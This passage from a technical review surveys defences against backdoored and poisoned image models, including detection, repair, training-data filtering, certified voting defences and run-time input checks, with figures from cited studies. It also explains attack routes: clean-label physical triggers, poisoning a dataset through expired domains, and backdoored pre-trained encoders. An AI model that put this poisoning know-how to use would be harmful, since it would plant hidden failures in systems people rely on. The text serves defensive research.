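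The defender needs some clean pictures, the number of objects of each class in the training data, and access to the raw predictions, but not to the weights. DistScan discards predictions with a confidence below 0.0005, counts the rest by class and divides by the total. It then compares the resulting distribution B with the training distribution R using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(B\,\Vert\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(R\,\Vert\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(B+R)$$

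KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In an invented example, the training data contain 50% cars, 30% pedestrians and 20% signs. A clean model whose raw predictions split 49, 31 and 20 has a divergence of about 0.00007. If a backdoor changes the split to 40, 25 and 35, the divergence rises to about 0.014, roughly 200 times as high. DistScan flags a model whose divergence exceeds a threshold.

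Wang and colleagues trained 288 models using two network types (YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN) and two standard datasets. They tested three attacks in which one trigger affects every object in the scene. The trigger makes the model mislabel the objects, miss them, or report many objects that aren't there.

| Effect of the trigger | Backdoored models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
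| Objects get the wrong label | 66 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Objects disappear | 70 of 72 | 1 of 72 |
| False objects appear | 68 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

Average accuracy was 97%. ODSCAN, an inversion method for object detectors, flagged none of the models, because it searches for a local trigger that turns one particular class into another.

These figures are optimistic because the researchers set each threshold to maximise accuracy on the models they were testing. They evidently set it separately for each attack, since the same 72 clean models produced a false alarm in only one row. A real defender doesn't know which attack to expect. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.91 or higher in every setting. It averaged 0.87 in a further test with 360 more models, other networks and attacks on individual objects.

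DistScan is also sensitive to its settings. With Faster R-CNN, the defender has to use cropped pictures of single objects, because accuracy falls from about 96% to 68% on full scenes. On one dataset, raising the confidence cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered accuracy by nearly as much.

The main experiments used patterns of varying size and position as triggers, not photographed objects. This matters less for DistScan than for an inversion method, because DistScan never searches for the trigger. It depends instead on how much the backdoor disturbs the model on clean pictures. Wang and colleagues kept only attacks that almost completely destroyed the model's performance when the trigger appeared. A sticker that affects one kind of road sign might shift the class shares much less than those attacks did.

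The reference numbers could also come from the attacker. DistScan is meant for models from untrusted suppliers, and the supplier is often the only one who knows the class counts. A dishonest supplier could run the backdoored model on clean pictures, count its raw predictions and publish those counts as the training statistics. The defender would need to count the labels independently, which requires access to the training data.

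### What the TrojAI programme taught

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop backdoor detectors for finished models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how NIST trained pools of clean and backdoored models for a series of competitive rounds. The first, in 2020, covered image classification, and later ones covered object detection, language, malware and other tasks. Teams could practise on a public set of models but had to submit their detectors as software, which NIST ran offline on hidden models. This prevented the teams from inspecting the test models by hand. Because each pool included clean models, false alarms also counted against a detector.

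Weight analysis and trigger inversion stood out. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and did best on small models when the defender had reference models for comparison, but it was much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion takes far more computing and was "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the models grew. Both needed a lot of reworking for each new type of task.

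A backdoor detector trained on a pool of models learns whatever separates the clean models from the poisoned ones. If every backdoor in the pool responds to a patch, the detector may learn the marks that patches leave. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors* notes that most of TrojAI's poisoned models have patch triggers and none has a semantic one. Success on patches can carry over badly to semantic backdoors, as it did for K-Arm, which looks for small triggers that these backdoors don't have. In the same paper, a classifier called ULP, trained on 90 clean models and 90 with semantic backdoors, reached a J of only 0.28 on new models, probably because it relies on the trigger being the same in training and testing.

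Methods designed for patches can still find some other kinds of trigger. FEUD, the search method that also describes its result in words, came from a TrojAI team and was built for patches. Reese and colleagues report the share of people who recognised each trigger from FEUD's pictures. The average was 59% for patches, 63% for objects in ordinary photographs, and 12.5% for triggers that changed the picture's style, which is what guessing would give. Among the objects, the share was 76–88% for a fork, a sandwich and a doughnut, but only 3% for an apple. An object with a compact, distinctive shape may be similar enough to a patch for the search to find it, whereas a change of style or a whole category of pictures is not.

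The pools also contained mainly backdoors that worked nearly every time. In a round on language models, every planted trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones. When the researchers tried the same four detectors on a small set of models with weaker backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier language round, however, weaker backdoors made little difference to detection. Weak backdoors matter for physical triggers because objects in ordinary photographs have often produced them, as the fork and the apple did.

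### Repair without detection

In its later years, TrojAI also ran rounds on repairing models. Reese and colleagues cite theoretical work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that repair could avoid some of the difficulty of perfect detection. Although some backdoors are cryptographically undetectable, a defender can sometimes make a backdoor useless without knowing whether it exists.

A textbook technique called self-correction shows how. Suppose the correct function f is linear, which means that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), and that its inputs are strings of bits. The defender has a copy f* that is wrong on a small fraction ε of inputs, including the attacker's trigger. Instead of asking for f*(x), the defender picks a random string r and calculates

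$$f^*(x+r)-f^*(r)$$

Each of the two inputs is random on its own, so if the copy is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that it is wrong on at least one of the two is at most 2ε. If the copy is wrong on one input in a million, the method returns the right answer with a probability of at least 99.9998%, even for an input containing the trigger. The defender never learns whether there was a backdoor. But the method requires knowing that the correct function is linear, and image classifiers have no such simple structure.

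For vision models, the practical alternative is to retrain the suspect model on trusted pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning (continued training on a small clean set) often leaves the backdoor in place because nothing in the clean pictures activates it. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) therefore replace the missing trigger with small pixel changes that make the object detector fail, and train the detector to give the right answer despite them. They expect the search for such changes to find ones that activate the backdoor, because that is an easy way to make the detector fail.

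The defender doesn't know whether the attacker wants objects to get a wrong label or to disappear, so the search allows for both. It starts with an object that the model recognises correctly, such as a stop sign, and changes only pixels inside its box, each by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Let s_gt be the model's score for the correct label, s_oth its highest score for any other label, s_max its highest score overall, and τ the score below which the model discards a prediction. The two goals are

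$$\mathcal L_{\text{wrong}}=\mathrm{softplus}(\tau-s_{\text{oth}}),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{gone}}=\mathrm{softplus}(s_{\max}-\tau)$$

where softplus(t) = log(1 + eᵗ), a smooth function that rises with t. The first loss falls as a wrong label approaches the threshold, and the second falls as all scores drop towards it. The search minimises a weighted mixture of the two and gives more weight to whichever is already lower. (Another term encourages a single wrong label instead of several.) Because scores lie between 0 and 1, neither goal's weight can exceed about 73%, so the search always pursues both to some extent.

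The repair step then trains the model on the original picture x and the altered picture x′:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{OD}(x)+\mathcal L_{OD}(x')+\frac{\lambda}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J}\big[\mathrm{softplus}(\tau-s^{\text{gt}}_j)+\mathrm{softplus}(s^{\text{oth}}_j-\tau)\big]$$

L_OD is the usual training loss for an object detector, and J is the set of predictions that match the chosen object. The terms in brackets push the correct label's score above the threshold and all other labels' scores below it. They apply only to the chosen object because the usual loss covers many predictions, mostly of background, which would outweigh the correction.

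Dunnett and colleagues tested three network types on everyday objects (Pascal VOC) and traffic signs (MTSD), using 500 and 100 clean pictures respectively. The table gives median results. For wrong-label attacks, the last column shows the share of objects with the trigger that the model still labelled correctly.

| Dataset | Repair | Clean performance kept | Attack success rate | Correct despite trigger |
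|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | Ordinary fine-tuning | 98% | 95% | 10% |
| Everyday objects | Adversarial fine-tuning | 90% | 16% | 68% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary fine-tuning | 105% | 72% | 36% |
| Traffic signs | Adversarial fine-tuning | 91% | 4% | 86% |

The repair is weaker against disappearance attacks than the medians suggest. These attacks still succeeded 25% of the time on traffic signs and 38% on everyday objects. On traffic signs, the extra terms in brackets raised the success rate of disappearance attacks from 14% to 25%, while lowering that of wrong-label attacks from 24% to 1%. A different version of the repair would be better for an owner who is mainly worried about the detector missing a stop sign, but the owner would have to know that beforehand.

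Dunnett and colleagues also tested the repaired traffic-sign models on photographs of signs with real triggers attached. They report the results only in words and a plot. The attack success rate was typically the same as with digital triggers or "stronger", which they take to mean that real triggers work at least as well. The median share of signs labelled correctly was similar, but some models did much worse, probably because of lighting, viewing angle and print quality. The repair therefore seems to work on photographs too, though less reliably. The backdoors were planted with digital triggers, in a blue chosen to suit the real ones, so the test doesn't cover backdoors planted with photographs.

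The attacks also predate the repair, so they were not designed to evade it. A sticker changes pixels far more than the search allows, so the method depends on small changes activating the same weakness as the real trigger. An attacker might be able to train a backdoor that ignores small changes and responds only to large ones.

An owner who repairs every downloaded model doesn't have to worry about false alarms, but risks making every model perform worse. If 1% of the models have backdoors, 99 out of 100 repairs are done on clean models and may still reduce performance by about a tenth. (Dunnett and colleagues measured this loss on backdoored models, and clean ones may lose less.) The owner also can't be sure the repair worked. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because weaknesses may remain after any of the repairs TrojAI tried.

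### Where trusted models and data come from

Repair requires the smallest amount of trusted data. A city that runs traffic cameras can photograph and label 100 signs itself, and even when the repair used only 25, attacks on the repaired models succeeded just 11% of the time. Reference models require much more, because someone must have the full training data and be confident that it is clean.

Using a well-known public dataset doesn't guarantee this. Reese and colleagues describe how parts of some large collections are hosted on web domains that have since expired. An attacker can buy such a domain and replace the pictures, and anyone who downloads the collection afterwards gets the poisoned version. If the supplier and the defender both train on it, their models have the same backdoor, so the suspect model looks just like the references and passes.

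Pre-trained networks create the same problem. BadEncoder, an attack that Reese and colleagues summarise, plants a backdoor in a network that extracts features from pictures, and the backdoor survives when others adapt the network to new tasks. If a defender built reference models from the same backdoored network that the supplier used, they would all contain the backdoor. The models in the mystery shopping study avoid this if the authority trains them from scratch, but few organisations could afford to do that for a large modern network. Adversarial fine-tuning may be vulnerable too, because Dunnett and colleagues did not retrain the part of each object detector that extracts features. They found that retraining it brought no benefit, but their attacks had not specifically targeted that part.

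Shared flaws can sometimes help a comparison. Models trained on ImageNet tend to share the tennis ball shortcut, so comparing them should cancel it out and reveal mainly what the supplier added. However, an owner who wants to find every exploitable weakness would learn nothing about the tennis ball. An attacker could also choose a trigger that clean models already partly respond to, so that the backdoor only strengthens an existing tendency. The mystery shopping study left this case out. When choosing a category of pictures for a backdoor, its researchers excluded the one that clean models were already most likely to confuse with the target label.

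## Checking the training data

A defender who holds the training set can look for a backdoor without a trusted model to compare against. They can check each picture against its label, find out who supplied it, or retrain the model without some of the pictures to see what changes. But they still need an assumption about which pictures to suspect. They can assume that the poisoned pictures have an unusually strong effect on the model, that they conflict with their labels or with the clean data, or that the attacker could insert only a few.

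### The strongest feature in the data

Khaddaj and colleagues, having argued that a trigger looks like any other feature unless the defender assumes something, assume that it is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure strength by how much one more example with a feature changes the model's output on other pictures that have it. Let g_φ(k) be the average output on pictures with the feature φ when the model has trained on exactly k other pictures with that feature. The strength is then

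$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

The output here is the margin, the amount by which the score for a picture's label exceeds the highest score for any other label. Suppose the average margin on poisoned pictures is 2.0 after training on 50 other poisoned pictures and 2.1 after training on 51. The trigger's strength at k = 50 is then 0.1. Grass is a weak feature by this measure, because training on one more picture of grass hardly changes the model.

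The assumption follows partly from the attack's success. Without poison, the margin for the attacker's label on triggered pictures is low, and with all p poisoned examples it is high, so the strength must be high somewhere in between. The average strength over that range is

$$\frac{g_\phi(p)-g_\phi(0)}{p}$$

An attacker who inserts many more examples than the backdoor needs therefore makes the average strength lower.

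The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so Khaddaj and colleagues estimate the effect of every picture on every other. For each attack they studied, they trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random part of CIFAR-10, usually half. For every picture z, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts the margin on z from the pictures in the training subset S′:

$$\text{margin}(z;S')\approx\sum_{i\in S'}w_{z,i}$$

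The weight w_{z,i} estimates how much training on picture i helps the model give z its label. Poisoned pictures help one another in this sense. If a frog with a red square has the label "airplane", ordinary aeroplanes do little to teach the model that label, but a truck with the same square and the same label does. For a group G among n training pictures, the strength is roughly the average help that members get from one another minus the average help they get from everyone else:

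$$s(G)\approx\frac1{|G|}\sum_{z\in G}\Big(\frac1{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}w_{z,i}-\frac1{n-|G|}\sum_{i\notin G}w_{z,i}\Big)$$

If these averages are 0.02 and 0.001, for example, the group's strength is 0.019.

Khaddaj and colleagues proved that the strongest group of the right size consists of exactly the poisoned pictures, if the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough gap and the linear formulas are accurate enough. Finding that group with certainty would take too long, so their algorithm starts with a random group and repeatedly makes the swap between a member and an outsider that raises the group's strength most, until no swap raises it. It tries several group sizes because the defender doesn't know the right one. They ran this search 1,000 times for each size, scored every picture by how often it ended up in the final group, removed the 10% with the highest scores and trained a new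 model on the rest.

They tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10. In the four dirty-label attacks, retraining raised the share of triggered pictures classified correctly from 11–50% to 83–85%. In the four clean-label attacks, it raised the share from 42–76% to 84–85%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Some loss is unavoidable when the defender removes 10% of the pictures and the attacker has poisoned only 1.5%, because at least 85% of the removed pictures are then clean.

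The assumption failed at first in one dirty-label attack that poisoned 5% of the data, or 2,500 pictures. A random half of the dataset contained about 1,250 of them, enough for a full-strength backdoor, so adding one more made no difference and the estimated strength was close to zero. The estimates separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUROC of only 0.61. When the researchers trained on random subsets of 30% instead, with about 750 poisoned pictures in each, the AUROC rose to 0.99. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which pictures were poisoned, but a defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which gave accurate estimates.

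Each size requires training another 100,000 models. If a small network takes one minute to train, training them all takes 69 days on a single machine, and a modern face-recognition network takes far longer to train.

### Whether a real object would still be strongest

Every trigger in these experiments was digital, so each poisoned example taught the model the same thing. Sunglasses vary from one photograph to the next, and honest employees wear them too. Those employees' photographs count towards the same feature but have other labels, so they weaken the link between sunglasses and the attacker's label. The algorithm might also remove these photographs along with the poisoned ones.

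A face dataset contains strong natural features as well. If the model has only a few photographs of Carol, adding one helps it a great deal to recognise her in the others, so her photographs reinforce one another much as poisoned ones do. The formal assumption compares the trigger only with features that have the same number of examples, but a defender who doesn't know how many examples are poisoned has to search groups of many sizes, and some of the groups found may just be photographs of one person.

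One small experiment suggests that a real object can still be a very strong trigger. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) chose a target person who wore black glasses in most photographs and a second person who wore nothing on their face. They then added correctly labelled photographs of the target in sunglasses to the training set. A ResNet50 network mistook the second person in sunglasses for the target 26% of the time with none of these photographs added, and 75% of the time with 12 added.

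The researchers chose this pair because it suited the attack, so the figure is closer to a maximum than to a typical value. In another test with 23 added photographs, the rate was 62%, no higher than with 12. A random half of a dataset with 23 such photographs would contain about 12 of them. If the margin levels off in the same way as the rate, adding one more would seem to have no effect, which is the situation in which the strength estimate failed on CIFAR-10.

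Dao and colleagues also ranked the target's photographs by how closely their activations resembled those of the second person in sunglasses, then removed the closest 34 and retrained the model. The error rate fell from 62% to 6%, whereas removing 34 photographs at random gave an error rate of 70%. The 6% is well below the original 26%, which suggests that the target's ordinary glasses had been causing many of the mistakes. However, the ranking requires photographs of the attacker wearing the trigger, so it works only for a defender who already knows what to look for.

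### Photographs that conflict with the rest

A person can catch a dirty-label attack on a small dataset by comparing faces with names. Nobody has time to do that for a dataset of a million strangers, so a defender needs an automatic way to find pictures that don't belong.

*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* describes a method that divides the training data into subsets that "generalize only to themselves", meaning that training on one does not improve the model's performance on the others. For example, clean photographs of Alice and Bob don't help a model learn to call Bob "Alice" when he wears sunglasses, and the poisoned photographs don't help it recognise Alice's face.

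Khaddaj and colleagues tested this defence on their eight attacks. In six, it restored accuracy on triggered pictures to 85–86%, slightly better than their own algorithm, and it kept clean accuracy higher in all eight. It did worse on the two simpler clean-label attacks, reaching 82% and 71%, while their algorithm reached 84% and 85%. This weakness is expected, since a correctly labelled picture can be both poisoned and useful for learning its class.

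In a dirty-label attack, the conflict comes from the label rather than the trigger's appearance, so replacing a digital square with real sunglasses should not remove it. This assumption is therefore more likely to hold for physical objects than the one behind searching for a small fixed pattern. The conflict would be weaker if Alice often wore sunglasses, because her own photographs would also teach the model to associate sunglasses with her.

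Other filters look for conflict in the activations. In *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) group training examples that lie close together, without fixing the number of groups in advance. They then add the features of a representative member of each group to clean examples and check whether the model misclassifies those examples. Unlike Activation Clustering's rule about the smaller group, this test can still work when most of the photographs under a label are poisoned. But the features of a typical clean photograph of Alice also push the model towards "Alice", so the test depends on the poisoned group's features pushing much harder.

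*Effective defense against physically embedded backdoor attacks via clustering-based filtering* (Kutbi, 2025) applies clustering to triggers that are part of the scene. Such a filter works only if the poisoned photographs form their own cluster, which is uncertain when the trigger is an everyday object such as sunglasses. Clean photographs with sunglasses may join the cluster, and the poisoned ones may scatter because they show different people or because some are indoors and others outdoors. A filter that also used the labels could separate the clean photographs more easily, since each is still labelled with the person it shows.

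### Correct labels and no object

An attacker who wants to avoid wrong labels could add photographs of the target in sunglasses. This worked poorly in the 2024 experiments. When these photographs made up 5% or 10% of the target's training data, the attack succeeded at most 2% of the time for four of six pairs of people, and at most 57% of the time for the other two. The model can still recognise the target by their face, so it can classify the photographs correctly without relying much on the sunglasses.

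*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) describes an attack that puts neither wrong labels nor the trigger object in the training data. The attacker takes ordinary, correctly labelled photographs of the target and changes each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. These changes have nearly the same effect on training as mislabelled photographs of another person wearing the trigger, a pair of sunglasses. The finished model then misidentifies that other person when they put on the real sunglasses.

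Dao and colleagues tested this on networks already trained on a large general dataset. The attacker altered 26–30 pictures, or 10% of the target class and less than 0.3% of the training set. The table compares the success of their most reliable version, when the victim retrained the whole network, with that of an attack that added the same number of real photographs with wrong labels.

| Trigger object | Task | Altered pictures, correct labels | Real trigger photographs, wrong labels |
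|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Faces | 99% | 99.5% |
| Fake beard | Faces | 100% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | Animals | 75% | 73% |
| Phone | Animals | 62% | 56% |

These rates may be somewhat too high. The attacker used half of the trigger photographs to design the changes, and the test used all of them. Each trigger was also tested on only one pair of classes, chosen at random. The earlier version of the study tested six pairs of people and found more variation. With the permitted change halved and 5% of the target's photographs altered, success dropped below 50% for four pairs, and to 5% for one. Inspecting pictures closely therefore helps a defender somewhat, because making the changes harder to see often makes the attack much less effective.

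Someone has to alter pictures of the target that are already in the training set, which takes more access than submitting photographs. An organisation that takes its own staff photographs and keeps the originals could therefore find the changes by comparing them with the training copies. The attacker also needs photographs of the accomplice wearing the trigger, and has to know what type of network the victim will train. When the attacker prepared the pictures for the wrong type, the success rate fell to between 0% and 2.4%. Preparing them for four types at once gave success rates of 87–94% on three of them, but only 37% on the fourth, a small vision transformer.

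Dao and colleagues report that most of 15 published defences failed against the attack. Spectral Signatures and a related filter called SPECTRE could remove some of the altered pictures, often at the cost of flagging many clean ones. This partial success fits the theory behind Spectral Signatures, because only 10% of the target's pictures were poisoned, well under half. The altered pictures contain no sunglasses, but their activations may still stand out. (One method that repairs the finished model also did well.)

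False alarms do less harm here than when a defence rejects whole models. Suppose the target label has 300 photographs, of which 30 are poisoned. Spectral Signatures would remove 1.5 times as many, or 45. If these included all 30 poisoned ones, the owner would lose 15 of the 270 clean photographs. That is a small loss from a large dataset. If the owner didn't know which label the attacker chose and did the same for every label, this would remove 15% of the data.

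### Splitting the data and taking a vote

If the attacker can insert only a limited number of examples, the defender doesn't have to find them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into parts that don't overlap, train a separate model on each and have the models vote on every new picture. Each inserted photograph goes into only one part, so it can change at most one model's vote.

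The choice of part for each photograph must depend only on that photograph. Otherwise, adding one could move others into different parts and affect several models. Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder to choose the part. An attacker can work out where each photograph will go, but the guarantee already covers the worst placement. Training on the same data must also produce the same model every time, so they sort the photographs and fix the random numbers.

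Write n_c for the number of votes for the winning label c. If the defender breaks ties in favour of the label with the lower number, the result cannot change unless the attacker inserts or deletes more examples than

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

The indicator adds one vote to any rival that would win a tie, and the brackets round down. Suppose that 50 models classify a photograph of Alice: 34 label it "Alice", 10 label it "Bob", and the other six votes are split among other people. Each poisoned example can at worst turn one vote for Alice into a vote for Bob, which narrows the gap by two. After 12 such examples, the vote is tied at 22 to 22. The certificate therefore covers 12 poisoned examples if Alice wins ties, but only 11 if Bob does, because the twelfth would change the result.

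The certificate counts an altered picture as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so it covers half as many alterations as it does single deletions or insertions. It would have to extend to 52–60 changes to cover the 26–30 altered pictures in the attack by Dao and colleagues.

Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test pictures of handwritten digits against more than 500 inserted or deleted training examples. On two harder datasets, the certificates for half of the test pictures covered only nine such changes for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, and 20 for a set of German road signs with roughly 1,000 pictures for each of 43 signs.

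### Twelve examples against 143

Wenger and colleagues inserted about 143 photographs among 428 clean ones, an injection rate of 25%. At 15%, the bottom of the range they considered necessary, they would have inserted about 76. Both numbers exceed the limit of a certificate that covers only 12.

More models would not help on this dataset. A certificate for 143 examples requires a lead of at least 286 votes, so the defender would need at least 286 models even if they all agreed. Each model would then have about two of the 571 photographs, too few to learn to recognise ten people. With only 50 models, each would have about 11 photographs, including, on average, fewer than one clean photograph per person.

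A larger dataset helps only if it has enough pictures of each person. Raj and colleagues planted their backdoors with 500 poisoned pictures among roughly 600,000. Protecting against all 500 would require splitting the dataset among at least 1,000 models. Each would get about 600 pictures, fewer than one for each of the 1,283 people the networks had to recognise.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that this limit applies to other defences as well as voting. It conjectures that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to answer accurately, it can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. Recognising ten people presumably takes at least one photograph of each, so n is at least 10 and N/n is at most 57 in the volunteers' dataset, whatever the method. The figure of 57 is only a rough guide, because the conjecture leaves out a constant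 factor. If the conjecture is true, splitting and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn from as few examples as possible.

The defender could start with a network already trained on millions of faces. Such a network can learn a new person from far fewer photographs, so the defender can divide the data into more parts. But the certificate covers only the data that the defender divides, not a backdoor already in the pre-trained network.

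### Why the trigger's form doesn't matter

The certificate does not depend on what the trigger looks like. The calculation uses only the votes on one picture and the number of training examples the attacker could have changed. A photograph of Bob in sunglasses is voted on like any other picture, so the proof applies equally if the trigger is a pixel pattern, a hat or an open drawer. The defences that Wenger and colleagues tested had no such guarantee.

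The certificate must come from the vote on the photograph with the trigger. Twelve examples might be too few to change the answer for Bob's uncovered face but enough to change it when he wears sunglasses, because covering his eyes makes the models' predictions less certain and narrows the gap between the votes. An owner could calculate the certificate for each photograph as it arrived and refuse entry if it was too small, but this would also turn away some honest people in sunglasses.

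Even a large certificate proves only that the answer would have been the same without the poison, not that it is correct. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that these defences stop backdoors assuming the trigger doesn't already work on a model trained without poisoned data. A small square in the corner of a picture usually satisfies this assumption.

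A model may misidentify someone wearing sunglasses even if its training data contains no poison. In one experiment, the target wore black glasses, and a model trained with no added photographs mistook the other person in sunglasses for the target 26% of the time with one network type and 16% with another. Dao and colleagues think that the sunglasses both resembled the target's glasses and hid features the model needed to recognise the wearer. If most of the models in a vote made this mistake without being poisoned, the defence could certify the wrong name. To rule this out, the defender has to photograph people wearing such objects and check the models' answers against their real names.

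### Tighter certificates

Later work has made the guarantees larger by using the data more efficiently or by assuming a weaker attacker. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets each part of the data contribute to several models. An inserted example can then affect more votes, but each model learns from more pictures, and the guarantees improve overall.

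A defender who trusts the pictures and doubts only the labels can get a much stronger guarantee. Each of Levine and Feizi's models can then learn from all the pictures without labels, and use labels only from its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, this raised the certificate for half of the test pictures from nine inserted or deleted examples to more than 300 changed labels.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) improves certificates of this kind by calculating how many changed labels each model can withstand. The ordinary certificate is calculated as if one changed label were always enough to change a model's vote. In the vote of 34 to 10, with Alice winning ties, an attacker has to change 13 votes. If, hypothetically, each of those models needed at least five changed labels to change its vote, the attacker would need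 at least 65, and the certificate would rise from 12 to 64. The method gave stronger guarantees with a few parts than with very many, because robust individual models count for more in this calculation.

The exact calculation applies only to sufficiently wide networks and to attacks that change nothing but labels. It doesn't cover Wenger and colleagues' attack on face recognition, which added new photographs as well as wrong labels, or attacks that alter pictures but not their labels.

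*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) lets the defender set four separate limits on the attacker: how many training examples they can alter, and how much they can change each training picture, each label, and the picture the model has to classify. The defence trains models on many random samples of the data, rather than dividing it once, adds random noise to the pictures and labels, and averages the predictions. The certificate comes from a limit on how much the attacker can make these noisy datasets differ from the ones the defender would otherwise have drawn.

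An earlier defence that added noise without sampling could cover only minute changes. According to Levine and Feizi, the largest change it was reported to certify for two classes of handwritten digits was two pixels across all 13,007 training pictures. Rose and Oprea's framework can combine noise with a limit on the number of altered pictures. This suits the clean-label attack far better, because that attacker changes about 30 pictures slightly. The framework allows for replaced photographs but not inserted ones.

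The fourth limit, on how far the attacker changes the pixels of the incoming picture, fits a physical trigger badly because sunglasses change hundreds or thousands of pixels by a large amount. The defender can set that limit to zero and calculate the certificate for the photograph with the sunglasses already in it, as with the partition vote. The proof then covers any object again, but it no longer guarantees that Bob in sunglasses will get the same answer as Bob without them.

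## Checking inputs while the system runs

The attacker's trigger object has to be in front of the camera during the attack, so a defender can look for it by checking each picture as it arrives, without guessing what the object is or searching the training data for it. STRIP was an early check of this kind, but it blended whole pictures together, which made real objects fade. Newer checks change the picture more selectively and measure how the model's output changes.

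### Removing one region at a time

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes TRIM, a defence that erases parts of a picture one by one to find which one determines the model's answer. TRIM needs only black-box access to the model, with no training data or clean pictures.

TRIM divides the picture into regions using the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that outlines the objects and parts in an image. It drops tiny regions, merges those that overlap heavily, and sets aside any that cover more than a quarter of the picture. It then erases each remaining region in turn and fills the gap. In small pictures, a simple algorithm spreads the surrounding colours inwards. In larger ones, an image generator paints in something plausible. If x is the original picture, x̃ᵢ the version without region i, and f the model, TRIM calculates

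$$d_i=\mathbf 1\big[f(\tilde x_i)\neq f(x)\big]$$

which is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. It then erases every region with a value of 1 from the original picture and takes the model's answer to the result as final.

In one example, a small patch makes a traffic-sign model label a stop sign "turn left". Erasing any one letter of "STOP" or part of the pole doesn't change the label. When TRIM erases the patch, the label changes to "stop".

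The answer can also change because TRIM has erased something the model legitimately needs, such as the whole sign. The limit of a quarter of the picture is meant to prevent this, but it assumes that triggers are small and the objects that matter are large. On a set of ten ImageNet categories (ImageNet-10), Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy varied a setting that controls how many regions TRIM may erase. Raising it from 0.15 to 0.50 cut clean accuracy from 78.5% to 38.2% and increased the attack's success rate from 3.6% to 12.1%.

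The table shows some of the main results.

| Pictures and trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TRIM | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small patch | 97% | 3% | 91% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, "physical" patch | 100% | 5% | 94% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, two patches | 92% | 3% | 90% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, pattern that differs for each picture | 98% | 16% | 91% | 86% |
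| ImageNet-10, "physical" patch | 89% | 5% | 80% | 78% |
| ImageNet-10, semantic trigger | 92% | 5% | 84% | 79% |

The "physical" triggers are simulated with patches added to the image file. The sizes given in the paper are 3, 7 and 24 pixels square, at most about 5% of the picture. The only real objects in the paper are sticky notes with misleading handwritten words, such as "bicycle" on a hat. After TRIM erased the notes, the models gave the right labels. This shows that TRIM can isolate a real object in a photograph, but the paper includes only a few such pictures, and the notes mislead the models because the models can read text, not because they contain a backdoor.

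Some real triggers would probably exceed the size limit. Wenger and colleagues used chain-link fences as triggers in their work on natural backdoor datasets, and a fence in front of a tiger can cover the whole picture. TRIM can still work against some large triggers. It cut the success rate of a pattern blended over entire CIFAR-10 pictures from 100% to 6%, possibly because erasing part of a spread-out pattern can weaken the rest. However, TRIM can miss a trigger when a second one in the same picture is enough to cause the wrong answer, since erasing only one of them doesn't change the output.

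Erasing and testing about 50 regions per picture is slow, so TRIM remembers regions it has already tested. A separate network turns each region into a list of numbers, z, and TRIM compares it with the stored lists:

$$\kappa(z_i,z_j)=\exp\big(-\gamma\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2\big)$$

The similarity κ is 1 for identical regions and falls towards 0 as they become more different, at a rate set by γ. When κ is above 0.9, TRIM can reuse its earlier verdict. After 1,000 pictures, only 28% of regions in ImageNet-10 still needed filling.

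This shortcut assumes that an object has the same effect in every picture, which is doubtful for accessories. Suppose the attacker wants the system to identify anyone wearing the trigger sunglasses as Alice, and Alice herself happens to wear them first. Erasing them from her picture doesn't change the answer, so TRIM would store them as harmless and might skip the test when Bob arrives in the same pair.

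Even with the shortcut, the version that uses an image generator takes around seven seconds per picture. That delay is acceptable at a door, but a car's camera would record more than 200 frames in that time. A faster version needs about 0.02 seconds to outline the regions and 0.02 seconds to fill each one, but filling and testing 50 regions one after another would still take about three seconds.

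### Changing the background

An object detector reports many objects in each scene, and a trigger may affect only some of them. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, a black-box check for these detectors with separate tests for triggers that create a false object and triggers that make a real one disappear.

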